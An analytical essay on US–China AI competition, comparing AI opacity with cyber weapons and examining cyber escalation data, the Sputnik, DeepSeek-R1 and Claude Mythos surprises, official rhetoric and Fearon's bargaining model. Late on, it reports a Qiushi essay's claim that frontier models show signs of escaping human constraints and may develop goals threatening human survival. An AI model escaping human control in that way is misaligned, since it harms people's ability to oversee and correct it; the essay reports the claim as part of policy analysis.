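If Buchanan's dilemma produced a strong spiral, hacking should provoke worse hacking and eventually military force. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen 2019) tested part of this prediction with a list of publicly known cyber operations between rival states. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the list.

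| | 2000–2016 | 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 272 | 433 |
| Spying | 54% | 61% |
| Disruption, such as blocking a website | 33% | 28% |
| Damage to the target's networks or their functions | 13% | 11% |
| Followed by a political concession | 4% | 2.8% |

In the earlier list, 89 of the 272 operations, about a third, drew cyber retaliation within a year. Of those 89 responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the other 35 were American operations against persistent Russian and Chinese hackers. Rivals who retaliated usually matched the severity of the original operation and rarely exceeded it.

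These figures suggest a spiral that dies out. If every retaliation drew further retaliation at the same rate, one operation would lead on average to

0.33 + 0.33² + 0.33³ + … ≈ 0.5

further operations. In Jervis's arithmetic of arms races this is the stable case, where each response is smaller than the last. The severity scores point the same way. On a scale that runs to ten, for a cyber incident that directly causes mass deaths, no operation through 2020 scored above six.

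Hacking may even replace more violent retaliation. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, cyberattacks blocked Turkish bank and government websites, which was much milder than a missile strike. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer a way out of escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham cite a survey in which Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

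The list has serious gaps, though. It leaves out every operation that stayed secret, and the retaliation figures cover only responses by hacking, not by force, although RUSI, a British defence institute, also finds that states have been reluctant to respond outside cyberspace. The figures also do not measure how much states spent on hackers or how many networks they entered as a precaution.

There is some evidence for a milder spiral on that last point. Under President Obama, any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval. In 2018 President Trump gave military commanders more freedom, and Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, later wrote that the aim was to keep "toeholds from turning into beachheads". Treating every toehold as a possible beachhead is close to worst-case reasoning. This reasoning led to a more aggressive policy of intrusion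 and, according to a New York Times report cited by Buchanan and Cunningham, to more aggressive American preparations inside Russia's power grid.

### A crisis between the United States and China

Buchanan and Cunningham accept most of this record but doubt that it would hold in a confrontation over, say, Taiwan. When they wrote in 2020, the last serious military crisis between the United States and China had been in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. Neither country built up its offensive hacking until the mid-2000s. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) also found no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and no basis in research for confidence that such operations would calm one. The Atlantic Council had published Jensen and Valeriano's more hopeful conclusion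 in November 2019.

In peacetime, a government that finds an intruder in its military command network can investigate and clean up. In a crisis, it may fear that the network will fail before it can use its weapons, which is a reason to strike early. Its leaders will already suspect the rival of hostile plans and may be angry, and the specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be in the room.

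That suspicion changes what the same evidence means. Suppose a burst of messages from an intruder's hidden code is three times as likely when the intruder is preparing an attack as when it is spying. Then, by Bayes' rule,

odds of an attack after seeing the burst = 3 × odds before

If officials put the chance of an attack at 5 percent beforehand, the burst should raise their estimate to about 14 percent. If a crisis had already brought their estimate to 30 percent, the same burst would raise it to 56 percent. A long record of calm reactions in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of how governments would react in a crisis.

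Buchanan and Cunningham found that American officials had thought about this danger, but saw no sign that China had studied it carefully. The two countries had no crisis communication channel specifically for hacking, and China's growing conventional strength gave it less reason to hold back. But the Chinese evidence was old and scarce, and Buchanan and Cunningham acknowledge that their findings could also support the opposite view, since Chinese writers may have ignored the risk because they thought it manageable. The article concludes only that the risk "cannot be dismissed".

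### Where AI is different

AI shares some of the opacity of cyber weapons, but for partly different reasons.

| | Cyber weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner hides | The flaw, the access and the target | Unreleased models, ways of getting more out of them, military uses |
| What disclosure destroys | Often the weapon's whole value | Little of the model's ability, though it may help rivals copy it |
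| What outsiders can test | Almost nothing before an attack | Released and open-weight models, but not secret ones |
| Physical base | Small and hard to identify | Large data centres and their chips |

The most important difference is probably that disclosing an AI capability does not weaken it. When Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models in December 2026, the models became no less capable. A rival that learns of a hole in its network can repair it, but it can't remove another country's ability to design drugs or write software. In this respect AI is closer to a missile than to Stuxnet. A developer can also reveal a result while hiding the method, as the Americans did with stealth. Rivals may not believe a score alone, but the developer can let them watch the model solve a new problem.

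Some military uses of AI are more like cyber weapons. If a navy revealed how its software recognises enemy ships in satellite pictures, the enemy could disguise its ships. Models that find software flaws fall somewhere in between. A stock of secret flaws shrinks as defenders repair them, but a model can still be used to find new ones after each repair removes a possible weapon.

Outsiders also have much more evidence about a country's AI capability than about its cyber weapons. The British and American governments could test China's Kimi K3 within a week of its release, whereas testing a foreign cyber weapon requires both the weapon and a copy of its target. Satellites can photograph the equipment needed to cool hundreds of megawatts at Huawei's Horinger campus, but Stuxnet left nothing for them to photograph.

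The central mechanism of the cybersecurity dilemma is also missing from most AI development. Cyber preparations are threatening largely because they take place inside the rival's networks, whereas a developer trains a model in its own country. A new data centre spotted in a satellite picture may worry a foreign government, but much less than an intruder in its military command system would.

That makes AI look safer than hacking, but governments have responded calmly to hacking partly because most operations did little damage. Under the rule for precaution, a government arms if p × L exceeds c, and in hacking the loss L was usually small. A government that believed AI could give a rival a decisive military advantage would face a far larger L, and might act on a much smaller probability. Twenty years of mild responses to blocked websites and stolen files are weak evidence about what it would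 do.

Opacity could also create a cybersecurity dilemma over AI itself. A government that cannot judge a rival's unreleased models from outside has a reason to break into the company that makes them. If the company found the intruder, it could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to read test scores, steal the weights or sabotage the next training run. Even if the intruder only wanted to check that its own country was not falling behind, it would have no convincing way to say so.

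## Reactions to technological surprise from Sputnik to DeepSeek

A government that cannot see inside a rival's laboratories may learn of an advance only when everyone else does. A technological surprise is an advance that an observer had thought unlikely, at least so soon or from that source. The same event may astonish newspaper readers but only confirm what an intelligence service has already reported. Observers may also find different things surprising about an advance, such as what the technology can do, what it cost, when it arrived or who made it.

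The Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in October 1957, as did the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In 2026, the American model Claude Mythos Preview alarmed people in China.

| | Sputnik | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Surprised the public but not the CIA | Little surprise, since OpenAI's o1 could already do as much | The main surprise |
| Cost | Played little part | The main surprise | Little surprise, since the price was high |
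| Timing | The CIA had the year but not the day | Sooner than many American developers expected | Unclear |
| Maker | Americans had expected to be first | A Chinese company few Americans knew | No surprise |

### A satellite that Moscow had announced

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the CIA's warnings before the launch. In the summer of 1955 the White House and then Moscow announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 it revised the date to 1957.

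The CIA did not know what day Sputnik would launch. In April 1957 it saw signs of a coming launch, but could not tell whether the Soviets were about to orbit a satellite or test an intercontinental missile. A report in July quoted a Soviet scientist who expected the satellite to go up in September or October. Another report, on 30 September, left the impression that the satellite was not ready, four days before it launched.

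Some of the best information about the Sputnik launch reached people who did not believe it. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled that the colonel in charge of an intelligence committee refused to circulate a warning because the information came from the Soviets. Page bet him a case of champagne that the launch would happen, and won. She remembered knowing the possible dates by May, though Ryan and Keeley found no report that early.

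Their study appeared in the journal of the CIA, which had an interest in showing that it had not failed. The dated estimates support its case, but the forecast was also partly lucky. In January 1956 the agency's scientists had thought a launch was possible as early as the end of that year. In a 1958 review, the CIA admitted that its analysts had predicted what the Soviets could do but never that they would do it.

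In 1955 President Eisenhower's administration chose the navy's Vanguard rocket to launch a satellite, rejecting an army proposal that promised a launch about a year earlier. Eisenhower wanted to stress science and keep the satellite separate from the missile programme. CIA officials had warned that the first country to launch a satellite would gain great prestige, but he gave this little weight.

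Five days after Sputnik, Eisenhower told reporters that it had not raised his apprehensions, "not one iota". Pictures from U-2 spy planes had shown him that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in long-range missiles. Few people outside the government believed him. Senator Stuart Symington called for a special session of Congress, a "missile Czar" and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. A congressman from Ohio accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". The CIA had briefed two congressional committees eight times on Soviet guided missiles in 1956 and 1957. The records of those briefings include no forecast of a satellite, though a few senior members had heard one.

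Eisenhower kept the U-2 pictures secret, even after Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, advised him in November to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. James Killian, who became his science adviser, thought Americans were alarmed partly because they did not know what their own country was developing. American secrecy therefore contributed to the panic, as did Soviet secrecy.

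The United States launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958. That year it also founded NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4 percent in 1966, but most of that growth came after President Kennedy decided in 1961 to send people to the Moon.

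### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, had described most of the work behind R1 before R1 existed. In February 2024 it published the method of reinforcement learning, or training by reward for good answers, that it later used to teach R1 to reason. In May it explained the design that made its models cheap to run. In November it let the public try an early reasoning model. In late December it released V3, the general-purpose model from which it made R1, with a technical report that put the cost of training at

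2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

The $2 was an assumed rental price. The report added that its cost figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Its free weights, its price, and DeepSeek's paper on how it had trained the model were new. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok put R1 on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

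On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. Investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips, which is a different worry from Chinese power. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million had been public for a month without causing a similar fall.

People in Washington quickly compared the release of DeepSeek's R1 to the 1957 launch of Sputnik. FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025) took its title from a remark by the investor Marc Andreessen. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek had surprised national security officials, although OpenAI had told senior officials that it was only four to six months ahead of its competitors. That estimate was close, since OpenAI had released a first version of o1 in September 2024, a little over four months before R1. Counting DeepSeek's November preview, the gap was only about ten weeks. But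 in December OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, which it had not yet released, so R1 made the two countries look closer than they were.

It is harder to establish whether American intelligence was surprised. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* notes that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", and infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. It also concedes that most of the agencies' work is classified, and that some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. In 1957 the press wrongly drew a similar conclusion about the CIA, but evidence of the mistake began to come out only in the 1970s.

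The policy response to DeepSeek was smaller than the one to Sputnik, and Washington founded nothing comparable to NASA. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* argued that DeepSeek still needed very advanced chips and got them through gaps and delays in American export controls. In April 2025 the government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but in July it said sales could resume. Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices.

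### What the six million dollars paid for

Within days of DeepSeek's cost claim, some of those quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek* suspected that the company had spent more money and used more computing power than it admitted. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) called the $6 million cost claimed for V3 "widely disputed".

Much of the dispute was about what the $6 million figure included. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000. Neither figure covers buying the chips, paying the staff or running the experiments that failed. DeepSeek may have reported the cost of each run honestly, but comparing $6 million with an American company's annual budget was misleading because the budget covered far more than one training run.

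DeepSeek may also have saved money on R1 by drawing on research that OpenAI had paid for. The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought DeepSeek might have distilled American models. Users still paid a low price for the model, whatever DeepSeek had spent to make it.

### Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos

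In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at finding software flaws. It gave no Chinese organisation access to the model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a set of translated Chinese reactions, found that few observers loudly doubted the company's claims. One pseudonymous security researcher joked that half the profession should jump into a river.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Anthropic's partners would learn of the flaws Mythos had found in open-source software and repair them first, while Chinese companies had to search for the flaws themselves. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software, so the delay gives attackers time.

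An article from Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, argued that if developers stopped selling access to their best models, companies that were behind would be unable to distil those models and would find it increasingly hard to learn how they worked. Until then, developers had sold this access, so rivals could study the models.

People close to the state responded by calling for a Chinese equivalent. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued that China now needed independent technology even more urgently. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, had called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou's firm could expect to profit from that conclusion, much as Mulliner's gun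 factory could in 1909.

By August, Chinese officials were anxious too. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described a private fear that the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* relayed a report from unnamed sources that Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers but was preparing countermeasures. Beijing may have held off because Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States on 24 September and China wanted a friendly atmosphere.

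In September the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also attacked American export controls and closed models, as Li had, so his article was partly an argument for Chinese technology policy and is better evidence of what Beijing wanted to say than of how frightened it was.

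The Chinese were reacting to an ability that its owner had described publicly. They could not test the description themselves or see what the American government, which Li lists among the model's users, was doing with the model. This case therefore fits the argument from opacity better than Sputnik or R1 does.

### When the signs are public

R1 has become a standard example of how hard AI is to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses it to argue that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to a rival's progress, because new algorithms can matter as much. The article discusses a proposal under which states would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. It warns that a state might misread a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud computing and attack needlessly, or miss a new method and do nothing.

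The argument about chips is sound, but DeepSeek had published its methods. An engineer who read its papers through 2024 would have known most of what was coming. R1 shows that one way of monitoring AI works poorly, but it doesn't show that monitoring AI is impossible.

The Cipher Brief lists other signs that the agencies could have followed, such as admiring profiles in the Chinese press from 2023, a large new office, and a scheme in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, that refunded developers up to about $34 million a year for computing. These signs look more telling now than they would have then, because plenty of Chinese companies had subsidies and large offices, and an analyst who warned about each one would soon have lost the reader's attention. The technical papers were much stronger evidence because they contained results that other engineers could check.

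Officials can miss public signs for ordinary reasons. They may distrust the source, as the colonel did in 1957, or the people who read the papers may not brief ministers. Some may also assume that a rival will take the same approach as their own country's companies. Mike Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told The Washington Times that nobody should be surprised when Chinese engineers find other approaches, since export controls force them to look.

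Surprise is therefore weak evidence that an advance was hidden. Suppose a government is surprised by 90 percent of the advances that a rival hides and by 60 percent of those that it announces. If the two kinds are equally common, the chance that a surprising advance was a hidden one is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

compared with 50 percent before anyone knew about the surprise. The percentages are invented, but the result would be similar for any government that pays little attention to what its rivals publish.

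### How long the overestimates lasted

After Sputnik, a panel of missile experts told the CIA that American experience with ballistic missiles lagged two to three years behind the Soviet Union's. Inflated estimates of the missile gap began that December and lasted nearly four years. Sputnik was not the only cause, since a Soviet missile test in August had contributed to the fear. Reconnaissance satellites eventually corrected the estimates, and Sputnik may have helped make that possible. Its flight set a precedent Eisenhower had wanted to set, that satellites could pass freely over other countries.

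American spending fell more slowly than estimates of Soviet missile numbers. When American intelligence corrected its estimate in September 1961, NASA was almost three years old and Kennedy had recently given it the goal of reaching the Moon. A government can correct a mistaken belief and still keep the programs it built while it held that belief. Few people would wish the United States had dismantled these programs, since much of the money went to science and education, which threatened the Soviet Union far less than missiles did.

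With R1, the correction took months. Anyone could download the weights. The Japan Times (2025) reported that by June there was a growing conviction in Washington that DeepSeek's capabilities might have been exaggerated and had relied heavily on American technology. Nvidia recovered and in July 2025 became the first company worth $4 trillion.

The correction may have gone too far. Less than a month earlier, DeepSeek had released R1-0528, a much stronger version of R1. Embarrassment over R1 could have led to underestimates, as Wohlstetter thought embarrassment over the missile gap had.

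China has no comparable way to check its fears about Mythos. It cannot download the model, and Anthropic's publications come from an interested party. The best substitute would be a Chinese model with similar abilities, which would at least show what such a system can do in practice. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a June prediction by Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, that China would have one before the end of 2026. ChinaTalk thought Kimi K3 showed that Chinese developers were getting close, but joint British and American tests found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking.

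Chinese analysts can also watch for attacks. Martin reported in September that disclosures of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but nobody had yet observed a matching rise in cyberattacks. The lack of a rise is mildly reassuring about criminals, but it is much weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service, which would try to keep its intrusions out of the statistics.

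## Whether governments now assume the worst about rival AI

Leaders in Washington and Beijing often speak about AI with alarm, but that doesn't show that their governments are planning for the worst. If a government is, its official estimates of the rival's AI should be higher than the data support, and it should justify its decisions by what the rival might be able to do rather than what it probably can do. Profit, prestige or economic growth also should not explain those decisions equally well.

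With AI, it is especially hard to rule out explanations other than fear of a rival. Battleships earned no money, so Britain's order for extra ones in 1909 was fair evidence of fear. But data centres earn money in peacetime. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion this year. The companies would probably want to spend much of that even if China had no AI industry.

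### What Washington says and does

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The original project, which built the first atomic bombs, began partly from fear of a German bomb, though Germany never came close to having one. The commission can only make recommendations, however, and private companies still build the leading American models.

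*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from more powerful people. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused AI development for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. Both men defend speed by warning of something terrible that might happen, but neither gives a figure for China's AI capability, so nobody can check whether they overestimate it.

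President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but also insists that the United States is leading China and everyone else. A government that assumed the worst about China would be unlikely to claim a lead, although presidents have other reasons to claim one. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set standards and gain economic and military benefits. Those benefits would be a reason to race even if the United States knew exactly how strong its rival was.

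The American intelligence agencies judged in their public threat assessment of March 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This claim was hardly inflated, since China's government had published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and it concerned China's aims more than its strength. Public estimates of China's strength have been fairly moderate. Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones, close to Jake Sullivan's figure of about six months.

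The Biden administration probably came closest to worst-case reasoning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread among its officials after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. If the three ideas are right, the loss L from coming second is enormous, and even a small chance of a Chinese win justifies expensive precautions. This reasoning depends little on opacity, because an official who believed all three ideas would fear a rival six months behind even if American inspectors worked in every Chinese laboratory.

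Trump's officials are divided over whether AGI is near, and several reject the idea. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States is not racing consistently. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that an earlier decision to resume sales of a weaker chip angered Washington's national security experts. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defended such sales by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Someone could share that view and still fear China, but selling the chips is an odd policy for anyone planning against the strongest AI China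 might have.

In November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

### Companies and the race story

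The Transformer article draws on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues about how technology companies helped persuade Washington that it was in a race. According to the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". If the official was right, the claim was inflated, but the intelligence service does not seem to have believed it.

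Other warnings had more effect. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt and including many industry insiders, said China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI. The next year Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, won a defence contract worth $249 million. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If Wang meant to include private companies, the claim is hard to reconcile with Chan's figures. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

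Companies also invoke China to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

This is good evidence that companies profit from the race story, but it doesn't show that the story is false. Companies also want different policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips for China, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Washington has done some of what each wants, so commercial pressure may explain the inconsistency of American policy better than any single fear of China. Transformer also has a stake in the subject, which it discloses. Its main funder also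 financed two of the research institutes that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that there are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that careful selection can support any story. A lobbyist in 1909 could exaggerate how many battleships Germany would build, but everyone agreed that battleships were what to count. Opacity may therefore contribute to exaggerated threats even when it does not lead officials to plan for the worst.

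### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre's case against calling AI competition an arms race rests on Michael Wallace's definition. Under that definition, two or more countries must increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not because of pressures at home. They must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions. The comparison fails on spending growth, which can reach 20 to 25 percent a year in Wallace's arms races.

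Newer figures make the result look less clear at first. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The average annual growth factor is

(1.8 / 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 1.31

or about 31 percent a year before inflation, faster than Wallace's fastest races. But Wallace's test applies to military spending as a whole. An extra $1 billion over three years, in a budget of more than $700 billion, adds less than 0.05 percent a year. If American defence spending did grow at an arms-race rate, AI would not be the reason. In a later interview summarised by Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the military that learns to use the technology best.

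Even the spending figures are uncertain. The $5 billion that Scharre cited for fiscal year 2020 was an independent estimate by Bloomberg Government. It was about six times the Pentagon's own request a year later, presumably because the two figures are based on different definitions of AI. Both are public, but a Chinese analyst trying to work out what the American military spends on AI would still have to choose between them.

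Palantir and Scale AI pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Under Wallace's condition about pressures at home, any increase they won by lobbying would count against calling the competition an arms race. Most researchers reach Scharre's conclusion for a simpler reason. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. The military part may be growing. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could change the AI race* (Bego, 2026) lists a boom in defence technology among the trends that might make the race more about security.

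A rivalry can fail Wallace's test and still produce a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race creates such a dilemma, because each country sees the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent, and its response then seems to prove that the race was real. Transformer gives a small example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American Action Plan, a public document, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

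### What Beijing says and does

China's main planning documents are mostly about economic growth. The AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and coping with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chan describes several separate aims: cheaper and more efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in physical products such as robots and cars. Robotics is one of the main targets of a new $138 billion state investment fund.

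Semiconductors are the exception. Chan describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Chinese chips took nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Chan attributes the urgency largely to American actions, first against Huawei and then against advanced chips in general. The United States acted for its own security and China responded, much as the security dilemma predicts. But China was responding to published controls and to chips its companies could no longer buy, so it did not need to guess at a hidden American capability.

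The essay that attracted most attention in November 2026 was *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), published in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that traditional assessment methods struggle to predict the limits of what advanced AI agents can do. Qing Yuan also wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

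Qing Yuan thus accepts something close to the claim that AI capability is opaque, but sees this uncertainty about AI everywhere as a reason for countries to manage the danger together. Qing Yuan also fears that faster military command systems and mistaken algorithms, on either side, could escalate a conflict. The essay criticizes "individual countries", plainly aiming at the United States, for treating AI too much as a security matter and restricting exports. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website opposed countries that put their own security above that of others, and proposed building trust through less sensitive work such as disaster relief.

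The essay is poor evidence that Beijing assumes the worst about American AI. It serves Chinese interests, since Beijing wants the export controls lifted. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

Other Chinese writers sound confident. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) wrote in September that the gap with the United States was still narrowing and that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws. The security minister's warning about Mythos appeared the same month. Zhou was praising Chinese open-weight models and the minister was attacking American export controls, so both had reason to choose evidence that supported their arguments.

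### Whether officials expect too little

Rendall and colleagues say China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". A secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan, but a large one would need many chips in one place. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power. This is better evidence than the wording of a plan, since satellites can see large data centres, but it is weaker evidence against a small project or one that spreads its work over rented chips.

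China's modest aims may also reflect limited resources. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes them to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. If the chip shortage is the main cause, China's aims could change quickly once its factories catch up. Chinese developers' ambitions already go beyond the government's plans. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

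American officials could therefore be expecting a rival to stay content with less, the mistake that Wohlstetter found in forecasts of Soviet missiles after 1961. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that policymakers concentrate on chips, cloud services and models because those are the most visible parts of the industry, while China strengthens its position in less visible parts. Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI looks weaker now that Ethan Mollick, for one, considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost an AGI. All this shows that policymakers can be unsure about a rival's AI and still be complacent, though not that China is secretly ahead. Rendall and colleagues expect such complacency from policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction.

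### What the public record can show

Public records show what governments say, buy and allow. They do not show how likely officials think the worst case is, and official actions reveal less about this than one might expect. Under the rule for precaution, a government that arms shows only that it believes

p > c / L

where p is the chance that the rival's force is dangerous, c is the cost of arming and L is the loss from being unprepared. If arming costs a hundredth of the possible loss, a government that thinks the danger is 2 percent likely will behave exactly like one that thinks it is 90 percent likely. An observer who sees the spending cannot tell which government is frightened and which is just insuring itself.

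Declining a precaution can be more informative than taking one. Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggested that officials put p × L below the burden of refusing. Even that inference is uncertain, because they may have agreed with Sacks that the sales made America safer, or may have given in to a powerful company.

Each government may also not hold a single view of rival AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes both powers as internally divided over whether the race will end in a military contest. A defence ministry might plan for the worst while a trade ministry in the same government approves exports.

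On the public evidence, neither government clearly meets all three conditions for worst-case reasoning. Some American officials defend their decisions by citing frightening possibilities, but the published estimates of Chinese AI are not obviously too high. Profit and the hope of dominance also explain much of American policy. China's rush to make its own chips has a known cause. Secret estimates could overturn this judgement. Historians could test the Admiralty's sincerity in 1909 because they read its internal papers and an admiral's private letter, but the equivalent papers on AI are still closed.

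## When uncertainty about a rival leads to arming or attack

Game theorists can study worst-case reasoning without access to secret papers by working out what a sensible government would do with a given amount of information about its rival. A modeller specifies the players, what each knows and what each stands to gain, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. The results depend heavily on the set-up. In some models hidden strength leads to war, while in others everyone is safer if nobody knows who is ahead.

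### Fearon on private information

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight instead of settling. Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is then worth

0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each side, so both should prefer any peaceful split that leaves each of them with more than $30.

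Disagreement about strength can rule out a peaceful settlement. If each side is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. But Fearon considers this explanation incomplete, because the two sides could share what they know, agree on the odds and divide the money. He argues that they fail to do so because each has a reason to mislead the other. A weak state gains by seeming strong, and a strong one may need to hide how it would win.

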